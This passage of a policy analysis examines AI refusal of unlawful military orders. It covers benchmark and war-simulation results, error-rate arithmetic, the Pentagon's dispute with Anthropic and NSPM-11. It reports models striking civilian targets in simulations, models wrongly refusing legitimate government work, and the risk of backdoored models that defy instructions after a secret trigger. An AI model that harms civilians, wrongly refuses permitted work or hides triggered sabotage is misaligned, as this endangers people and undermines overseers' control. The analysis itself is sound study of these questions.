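Most models answer questions about the written rules fairly accurately. Johns and colleagues tested models on the 519 multiple-choice questions in ARMOR 2025, and accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Random guessing would score about 33%. The models did better on questions that required identifying stated facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than on those that required weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. Even the stronger models scored lower on questions about the treatment of detainees.

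The questions included all the relevant facts and listed the correct answer among three options, but real orders come with neither. Johns and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is ready to act autonomously.

Models did worse when they had to write a plan. Li and colleagues used WARBENCH, the test of 136 tactical scenarios, to measure how often the models' recommendations complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied most often, at 92.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small models designed to run on portable equipment scored between 31.0% and 38.5%.

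Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. Models that failed to mention the relevant legal constraint were more likely to violate it, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failures to identify the constraint. The strongest models tended to err on close questions of proportionality, while small models often approved direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

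The small models' results matter because a drone or munition may have to run its software on board. Compressing a model to fit such equipment made its legal judgement much worse. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5% after heavy compression. The small models also averaged between 17 and 31 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, which exceeded the researchers' five-second limit for battlefield use.

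These compliance figures are probably less exact than they look, because the three models that scored the plans (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also being tested. Expert checklists and majority votes reduce the risk of favouritism but do not remove it.

#### Drinkall's simulated wars

The tests above gave models one question or scenario at a time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines what models do over a longer conflict. It reports 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, six copies of the same model governed six fictional countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and air strikes. Five of the listed actions were strikes on purely civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee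 camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Another five were strikes on dual-use sites, such as ports and power facilities, which can be lawful targets depending on the circumstances.

All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations. Drinkall estimated the casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target by averaging those from three comparable attacks in the past ten years.

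| | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Estimated casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | Same, turns 10–14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

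The casualty estimates are crude, and Drinkall uses them only to compare models. The rise over time is still worrying, because it suggests that testing only a model's opening moves would make the model look safer than it is.

GPT-4o answered 95.4% of the ARMOR questions correctly. It also did well in an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts that plainly asked for violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90% of these prompts, and that GPT-4o was among those that refused more than 98%. But when it governed countries at war, it struck civilian targets in about a third of simulations. The list of targets gave each one's type, so the facts were clear, and GPT-4o had evidently learned the rules. It seems to have applied them less reliably when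 it was pursuing a goal and nobody had asked a legal question.

This comparison supports only limited conclusions. Nobody ordered the strikes, so the simulations tested whether models avoid unlawful means, which is only part of following the law. The models were general-purpose products that developers have since replaced, and a menu that includes a strike on a refugee camp is unlike any real planning tool. With only 30 simulations per model, some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

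The rate of civilian strikes per decision was low. Six countries taking up to three actions per turn over 14 turns can make 252 choices in a simulation. If they used all of them, civilian strikes made up 1.4% of Llama 3.1's choices and 0.4% of Gemini 2.5's. Small error rates can still produce many errors when a system makes many decisions, and this applies to wrongful refusals too.

### What the error rates imply

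Suppose an armed force gives a system 10,000 instructions, of which 10 are unlawful. The system refuses 90% of the unlawful instructions and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones. It will make 9 correct refusals and about 100 wrongful ones, and carry out one unlawful instruction. Around eleven out of every twelve refusals will be mistakes. Doctors have the same problem when they screen people without symptoms for a rare disease, because most positive results are false even when the test is accurate.

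These error rates are invented but not especially pessimistic. If a system has to get the facts, the rule and the judgement right to catch an unlawful order, and its errors at each step are independent, it needs to be about 97% reliable at every step to catch 90% of unlawful orders.

A system that is usually wrong when it refuses may still be worth having if the orders it stops are bad enough. Let *p* be the share of instructions that are unlawful, *s* the share of those that the system catches, and *f* the share of lawful instructions that it wrongly refuses. Let *H* be the average harm averted by a correct refusal and *C* the average cost of a wrongful one. Out of *N* instructions, correct refusals avert harm worth *N* × *p* × *s* × *H*, and wrongful refusals cost *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*. The benefit exceeds the cost when:

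*H* / *C* > *f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* *p*)

In the example, the right-hand side is (0.01 × 0.999) / (0.9 × 0.001), or about 11. Refusal therefore reduces total harm if the average unlawful order it stops would have done more than about 11 times as much harm as the average wrongful refusal.

| Share of instructions that are unlawful (*p*) | Share of those caught (*s*) | Lawful instructions wrongly refused (*f*) | Harm averted must exceed cost of a wrongful refusal by a factor of |
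| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 111 |

If one order in a thousand is unlawful, a system that catches 90% of unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones makes about 11 wrongful refusals for every correct one. Catching every unlawful order would lower that number only to about 10, whereas cutting the wrongful refusal rate to 0.1% would lower it to about 1.

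The result also depends heavily on what the system does. If a wrongful refusal means a staff officer spends ten minutes rewriting, then at a factor of 11 a correct refusal only has to avert harm equivalent to losing about two hours of the officer's time. Stopping one unlawful detention would easily do that. In a ship's missile defence, however, a wrongful refusal could sink the ship, and nearly all the orders to fire are lawful. If one order in a million were unlawful, the factor would be about 11,000. Even there, an unlawful or mistaken shot can do great harm. O'Connor recalls that the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

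The formula makes several simplifications. A refusal averts harm only if it prevents the act, and a determined commander may find another weapon or unit. A wrongful refusal does less harm if the user can quickly do the job another way. The formula also uses averages, although unlawful orders probably cluster in crises and a wrongful refusal can do far more harm in battle than in an office.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the share of orders that are unlawful, because no armed force publishes it and people may disagree about it completely. If the UN rapporteur Ben Saul is right about the American boat strikes, nearly every strike order in that campaign was unlawful. If the Trump administration is right, very few were. The same refusals by a system would be mostly correct on Saul's view and mostly mistaken on the administration's.

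Testing *f* is easier, but it still takes larger tests than the public studies have run. Several models refused none of the 519 ARMOR questions, but that result only rules out refusal rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that a system wrongly refuses fewer than one in 10,000 lawful instructions would take about 30,000 lawful test instructions without a refusal.

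### Refusing only manifestly unlawful orders

A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by having the system refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, as the law expects of soldiers. Suppose that 3 of the 10 unlawful instructions in the example are manifestly unlawful, and that the system refuses all three while wrongly refusing one in 10,000 lawful instructions. It would let the other seven unlawful instructions through.

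| | Broad refusal | Manifestly unlawful orders only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct refusals | 9 | 3 |
| Missed refusals | 1 | 7 |
| Wrongful refusals | about 100 | about 1 |
| Harm averted must exceed cost of a wrongful refusal by a factor of | 11 | 0.33 |

With the narrow threshold, refusal reduces harm overall even if a correct refusal prevents only a third as much harm as a wrongful one causes. Most refusals would also be correct, so users would have more reason to take them seriously.

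The catch rate in this example is plausible for bluntly worded orders, because the best models in Mavi and colleagues' experiment refused more than 98% of them. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* cautions that these refusals may not persist when users try to get around them, when conversations are long, or when a model acts with a lot of autonomy. The wrongful refusal rate is more speculative, because the public evidence doesn't show whether any model can keep it that low.

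The narrow threshold has a much better ratio, but it isn't necessarily the better choice. Broad refusal catches six more unlawful orders and causes about 99 more wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile if each of those six orders would do more than about 16 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. This may well be true for a tool that drafts detention orders, but it is much less likely for a weapon that protects troops under fire.

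An order can be very harmful without being manifestly unlawful. The seven that get through might include attacks that kill far too many civilians for a modest military gain. The strongest models in WARBENCH also tended to err in such cases, so a broad threshold would catch some of them but would probably produce many mistakes.

Bombing a working elementary school is manifestly unlawful, but the order to strike the one in Minab did not look that way because the target record was wrong. 袁 reports that satellite images from December 2025 showed what appeared to be many people playing in the school's yard. A system that compared those images with the record could have treated the strike as a flagrant case, without subtle reasoning about proportionality. Better information can therefore help a system with a narrow refusal threshold catch more unlawful orders. This should cause fewer additional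 wrongful refusals than broadening the threshold would, provided the system doesn't often mistake military sites for schools.

The threshold for refusing an order can vary by task. An armed force could let weapons that defend troops refuse only in a narrow set of cases, and let software that helps plan strikes days in advance refuse in a broader set, since a mistaken refusal at that stage does less harm and planners have time to check the facts.

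### Asking a lawyer each time

Another way to reduce errors is to have a human lawyer decide every legal question. If each of the 10,000 instructions takes a lawyer fifteen minutes, the total is 2,500 hours. Even if the lawyers make no mistakes, that is 250 hours for each of the ten unlawful instructions they catch. An armed force might gladly accept this workload to prevent an unlawful killing, but it is a lot of time to spend checking routine paperwork.

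For air strikes, the number of lawyers needed is probably manageable. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day at fifteen minutes each would take 250 hours, which 21 lawyers could cover in twelve-hour shifts. Complicated targets would take longer. The lawyers would also need accurate records, since a lawyer who saw only the old file on Minab would probably have approved the strike.

Delays add up much faster with AI agents, which may take thousands of small steps to complete a task and face a legal question at many of them. Pausing for fifteen minutes at each question would remove most of the reason for using an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should consult lawyers in some situations, but warn that doing so for every legal question would "dramatically decrease" an agent's efficiency. They add that their proposal would be much less attractive if following the law always reduced efficiency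 this much.

If the system in the example consulted a lawyer only when it was about to refuse, the lawyers would spend around 27 hours reviewing about 109 instructions, instead of reviewing all 10,000. They could prevent most of the wrongful refusals, but they would never see the unlawful instruction that the system had missed.

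## The objection that a system that may refuse cannot be relied on

A lawyer's review takes minutes that a crew under missile attack does not have. Some defence planners therefore object to any capacity for refusal in the tools troops depend on, however accurate the refusals are on average. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Armed forces plan operations around tools that work every time.
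2. Nobody can foresee when an AI system will refuse.
3. In a fast engagement there is no time to appeal against a refusal.
4. A system that may refuse is therefore a danger to its own side.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has publicly made much of this case. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him as wanting a "reliable, steady partner" who is "not going to wig out in the middle". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with President Trump, warned of the "operational uncertainty" that follows when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Both men were talking about a company, Anthropic, and it would take a further argument to show that a system that may refuse is also unreliable.

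### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, all while both limits were in force. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

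#### The missile question

During the negotiations, Michael asked Anthropic to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates this exchange to early December 2025 and gives two versions of Anthropic's answer. People familiar with the administration said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the first version "patently false" and said that every draft of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence and similar uses.

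Later accounts differ in the details. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile and places the meeting in January. In it, a defence official paraphrases Amodei as saying, "You could call us and we'd work it out." Michael's declaration to the California court dates the conversation to 4 December and states that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the company's limits.

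On a podcast in March, Michael gave a fuller account, which supports part of Anthropic's. He recalled raising the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, in connection with Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence programme. He said Anthropic offered an exception for it, and then another for a drone swarm. Amodei may still have suggested a phone call earlier. But by Michael's account, the company was willing to permit missile defence, and he objected to having to ask. He did not want a contract that worked by exceptions, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

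That is a better argument than the story of the phone call. A list of exceptions will always be incomplete, and a case it omits may come up during a fight. An unnamed Pentagon official made the same point to Albergotti: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

#### The Maduro raid and the single supplier

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that reportedly used Claude through Palantir's software. Afterwards, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denies expressing concern, and the California court treats it as undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use.

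Michael was still alarmed. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, quotes him wondering what would happen in the next such fight if "this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He raised this with Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. Claude had until recently been the only model authorised for classified work, and Michael said the Pentagon's leaders now saw how much they depended on one supplier and that they had no alternative. His solution was to sign up several companies on identical terms, "because I need redundancy". OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI soon agreed to supply models for classified use.

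#### The designations and the two rulings

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or force it to provide Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Trump and Hegseth both allowed a transition of up to six months, during which the military kept using Claude in the war on Iran.

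The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
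| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Later position | Designation set aside | Designation in force; rehearing petition pending in late November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also found no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The government's reasons had changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he dropped this claim in a second declaration and discussed only the risks of new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access to the model was not the department's "true concern".

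The D.C. Circuit applied a broader statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, argued that the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

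On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain at the start of December.

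Neither court had to decide whether a system that can refuse is militarily unreliable. The appeals judges reviewed the secretary's judgement deferentially. When they declined to suspend the designation in April, they were unwilling to manage how the department obtains vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their ruling shows that the Pentagon's concern can survive deferential review, but not that the concern is correct.

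### Which kind of "no" the officials feared

After the raid, Michael asked about an outage, a guardrail and a refusal in a single question. The officials had several kinds of fear, and the facts in Lin's order bear on each differently.

| What officials feared | Kind of "no" | Facts in the California order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic invokes its ban on autonomous weapons during an attack | Vendor restriction | The ban was a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it |
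| Anthropic switches Claude off during an operation | Withdrawal of service | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
| A guardrail blocks a request | General safety filter | The monitoring software on the government version cannot intervene |
| A new version arrives "poisoned" | Sabotage, which could look like a malfunction | The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it |

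On these facts, the missile scenario could not have happened as told. If the Pentagon had connected Claude to its missile defences, the model would have run on government systems, where Anthropic could not have seen what it was doing. The software would have worked without a phone call to the company. Using it without permission might have put the Pentagon or its contractor in breach of contract, but that could have been dealt with afterwards.

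Claude could still have declined because of its training, which Lin's order lists among the ways Anthropic makes its models safer. The government's main example of actual refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model built for the public can obstruct legitimate government work, much as the refusal studies found.

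None of the officials complained that Claude might refuse an *unlawful* order. A senior official told Albergotti that the Pentagon "has only given out lawful orders". If so, a system that recognised the law perfectly would never refuse a Pentagon order, and the only refusals to worry about would be mistaken ones. Thayer likewise objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful uses.

The appeals court's reasoning bears more directly on legal refusal than the officials' did. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A developer would also use training to build legal refusal into a model. On a literal reading of the ruling, a developer who trained a model to decline certain orders, even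 for good reasons, could be manipulating a product so as to deny its function. The court did not go that far, and this reading would be hard to defend if the government had requested the training or knowingly accepted it.

### Whether troops can rely on something that might refuse

No military tool works every time. Radars fail and interceptors miss, so planners estimate how often this happens and add spares. If an interceptor hits 80% of the time, firing two at the same missile gives a 96% chance of at least one hit, provided the misses are independent. Planners therefore need a failure rate that is low and known.

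Whether a system that may refuse is reliable enough to use depends largely on how often it wrongly refuses. Suppose an air-defence system already fails in 2% of engagements because of faulty sensors or software. If it also wrongly refuses one lawful order in 10,000, its failure rate rises to about 2.01%, which is too small a change to justify redesigning a defence. If it wrongly refuses one in 100, the failure rate rises to almost 3%, and a planner would have good reason to reject the system.

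The objection is stronger when many systems run the same model, because they are likely to refuse together, whereas mechanical faults mostly occur independently. If 100 batteries under attack each had a human crew with a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly refusing to fire, and the crews decided independently, there would be practically no chance that more than a handful refused. If all 100 batteries instead used the same model and the same data, whatever caused the model to refuse at one would probably cause it to refuse at the others, so there might be something like a one in 10,000 chance that none of them fired. The average number of refusals would be the same, but a city could be lost if every battery refused at once. Adding a second interceptor would not reduce this risk if the same software controlled it.

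Michael's call for redundancy makes sense, because having several suppliers protects a force if one company has an outage, goes bankrupt or changes its mind. It protects the force from a wrongful refusal only if a second model accepts the order, which is plausible but not guaranteed, since developers use similar training methods. Redundancy also lets a commander pass an order to another model when the first was right to refuse it.

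#### Comparison with a human subordinate

Armed forces already depend on people who have a legal duty to refuse some orders, including pilots and air-defence crews, so the possibility of refusal does not make a subordinate useless. Commanders can rely on these people partly because human refusals are rare and partly because a soldier who refuses a lawful order can expect punishment. An officer also gets to know subordinates over months, can ask what the difficulty is, and can usually give the job to somebody else.

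A model lacks most of these safeguards. The threat of a court martial will not deter it from refusing carelessly, so the developer has to achieve the same restraint through training and testing. However, a buyer can test a model on 30,000 staged orders before a battle, which nobody can do with a sergeant. A deployed model also does not get tired or frightened, or hear rumours about what the unit did last week.

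Anthropic also argued from reliability, but against using its current models in autonomous weapons. Amodei said they were not reliable enough to run such weapons without endangering troops as well as civilians. A model that never refuses can still pick the wrong target and put nearby soldiers at risk. Michael's complaint was about whether a system does what it is told, while Amodei's was about whether it does the job properly.

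### Whether anyone can foresee a refusal

A legal refusal, unlike an outage, depends on the order and the facts supplied with it, so staff could test for it in advance. They could run the orders for a planned operation through the same version of the model a week earlier and see which ones it refused. If it refused an order because of its target, they would have time to check the target, consult a lawyer or plan around the problem.

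Rehearsal works only if the model stays the same between the test and the battle. In California the government did not dispute that deployed Claude models are static, meaning they do not change by themselves. Anthropic cannot update them like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to deploy it. A buyer could require any supplier to provide static models and to let the buyer test and approve each replacement.

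Three difficulties remain. Current models are sensitive to wording, as the EdgeRunner study showed, so an order that passed in rehearsal might be refused when a tired officer phrases it differently. Battles also produce facts that nobody rehearsed, and these often determine whether an order is legal. Finally, an enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could create those conditions deliberately.

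Hidden refusal is the hardest kind to deal with. Michael worried that a rogue developer might train a model to ignore instructions or produce false information. Ordinary tests could miss this if the behaviour appeared only after a secret trigger. But a malicious employee could do it even at a company that had signed every clause the Pentagon wanted, so the risk does not come from a policy of disclosed legal refusal, and such a policy would not remove it.

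At the appeals hearing in May, the judges seemed concerned about unpredictability in general. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's concern that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. If opacity is a reason not to rely on a model when lives are at stake, it applies equally to a rival model designed never to refuse.

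Planners are largely right that refusals by current language models are hard to foresee. But the evidence comes from models that refuse on vague safety grounds or because of the wording of a request. A system with a narrow, written standard of refusal, tested on the buyer's own operational orders, should be more predictable, perhaps even more so than an outage, though no public test has yet shown this.

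### Ninety seconds

Michael is right that nobody can argue with a machine about the law of war in 90 seconds, and the point holds even when the machine eventually complies. On average, the small models in WARBENCH would have taken between a fifth and a third of that time to make a single decision.

But missile defence offers very few grounds for legal refusal. The target is an uncrewed weapon in flight, so intercepting it satisfies the principle of distinction, and there are no civilians nearby to consider. Michael himself described intercepting a missile in space as low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". A system that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would have no reason to refuse an order to intercept. The same applies to his other example, a laser that shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep.

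Some legal questions remain at the edges:

- The object may not be a missile. The airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down is the standing warning, and a satellite launch could cause similar confusion.
- An interception low in the atmosphere may drop debris on a town, perhaps in a neutral country. Unless the missile was heading somewhere empty, this harm will usually be small compared with the harm prevented.
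- Michael spoke of an autonomous "counterattack". If that means hitting the incoming missile, the law is fairly simple. If it includes a strike on the launch site, all the usual questions about nearby civilians return. For nuclear weapons, the Pentagon told the Washington Post that a human remains involved in every decision on their use.

Identifying the object correctly matters far more here than being able to refuse an order, and a military can settle most of the legal questions in advance. Lawyers can approve rules months beforehand on which objects a battery may engage, at what altitude and over what territory, so the software only has to apply them. If those rules are well written, a designer could leave legal refusal out of the final 90 seconds and lose almost no legal protection.

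A law-following system might have refused to help with the Maduro raid, because sending troops into another country to seize its president raises many more legal questions than shooting down a missile. But planning such a raid takes days or longer, and a refusal at that stage leaves time to appeal. A refusal with helicopters in the air could strand the people on board, which is what Michael feared. This is a good reason to make a system raise its objections early. The system could also distinguish between starting an operation and getting people out of one, since helping troops withdraw and treating the wounded will generally be lawful even if the raid was not. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model would make that distinction reliably under pressure.

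The planners' conclusion therefore holds for weapons in the last seconds of an air defence engagement, but not for planning tools, which do much more of the military's AI work.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, between the appeals hearing and the two rulings, Trump signed a memorandum that turned much of Michael's position into policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role.

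The central requirement, in section 2(c), is that agencies ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. No one may have the capability to "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The same section requires agencies to ensure that their AI systems comply with the law and government policy. It also requires the systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

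Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with these policies, including where they work as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense read the memorandum as welcoming every American AI company except Anthropic, with a waiver available so that the National Security Agency could keep using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

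This requirement plainly rules out a remote kill switch. It very probably rules out a contractual right to suspend service when a customer crosses the supplier's limits, because that right is a capability to prevent use. A supplier that quietly tightened a model's refusals in an update would also breach the requirement.

#### A refusal disclosed before fielding

The memorandum does not mention systems designed to decline unlawful orders. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, documents the standard, lets the Pentagon test it, and hands over a fixed version to run on government servers. The company then cannot see or stop the orders in any particular mission, and it cannot change the standard without supplying a new version for approval. On the most natural reading, section 2(c) allows this because it applies to capabilities that an outsider still holds after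 delivery.

The memorandum also defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". If the Pentagon's specification states that the system must decline orders to fire on the shipwrecked, then a system that declines such an order is performing as required, and would fail by obeying. The memorandum defines "chain of command" as the line of authority used "to accomplish a lawful objective", so an officer who orders a massacre is arguably acting outside it. A system that will help with any crime on request also seems poorly suited to meeting the duty to operate in accordance with the law.

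A sceptical official could reply that the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for legality, which can be read as leaving compliance entirely to them. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards "a given set of objectives", with no mention of whether they are lawful, so the government could ask for the means to train the refusals out. Controllability includes taking corrective action as needed, which suggests that an authorised person should be able to override a refusal. If a company's model often refused lawful orders, an agency might also call this a pattern of conduct and end the contract.

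A supplier could meet most of these objections by agreeing with the buyer in writing on a standard for refusal, a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, and a test for each new version. Excluding the weapons with the shortest reaction times from the arrangement would also help. But such a contract cannot resolve a disagreement over what the law allows. An agency that believes its order is lawful will regard the refusal as a product failure, however carefully both sides drafted the specification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what it may lawfully do.

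## The objection that neither companies nor machines should decide what is lawful

Emil Michael argues that elected officials decide what is lawful. In February 2026, while Anthropic was still resisting the Pentagon's terms, he told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations "and people comply". He would not let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", calling that "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. President Trump wrote in a post that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", not a "Radical Left AI company", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026).

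Michael is persuasive about who should make the rules. Voters who dislike a surveillance law can vote out the legislators who passed it, but they have no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. He went further when he said that agencies should determine how to implement the rules. A system that refuses an order Congress has plainly forbidden adds no rule to those Congress has passed, but it does act on a reading of the law that the responsible official may reject.

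Some critics of military AI share the worry about companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who fears that the Pentagon wants models with too few safeguards, told The Intercept that corporations are gaining power over "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations", including the design of the guardrails.

A company could reply that declining a sale isn't legislating, because the government can buy from another supplier. That reply was weak while Claude was the only model cleared for classified work, but it has become stronger as other suppliers have signed up. Michael doesn't object to all safeguards. He told the same reporters that the Pentagon wants guardrails, but "tuned for military applications".

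### The "any lawful use" clause

Hegseth had already turned the argument into contract policy. In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), dated 9 January, he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. His stated reason was that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as intended.

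On Defense One's (2026) reading, the clause holds AI to the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher one for machines. The clause also stops companies from ruling out uses for technical reasons. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agreed in February to offer ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, "all lawful uses" meant that the company could impose no restrictions on moral or technical grounds. A developer that thinks its model is too unreliable for a lawful task can warn the buyer but cannot forbid the task.

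Government officials then have to judge whether the model is good enough. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on procurement law, argues that the clause shifts this responsibility to the government while retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking its acquisition workforce.

Hegseth's order does not require a model to carry out unlawful instructions. A draft clause for civilian agencies came closer to regulating refusal itself. In *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, proposed a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft barred systems from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It arguably still allowed legal refusal, since refusing a task that a statute forbids is hardly discretionary.

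The GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain their models. Vendors could therefore have kept a refusal trained into a model, even if it reflected the company's own values, but would have had to remove the same refusal from a separate filter. In June the agency issued a new draft that pulled back from the sweeping licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

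### Law instead of company values

*Law-Following AI* accepts much of Michael's premise. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that AI developers are a narrow slice of the population, and they think critics are right to contest the values developers build into models. They propose using the law as the limit instead. They argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. A US statute must pass two chambers with different electorates, and courts can strike it down if it violates the Constitution.

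O'Keefe and colleagues also give practical reasons for using law to constrain AI agents. People agree much more about which texts count as law than about which ethical principles are correct. They also have an established procedure for settling disputes about what a law means, but nothing similar for ethical disputes. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law will always be a sufficient constraint, or that AI agents should never reason about morality.

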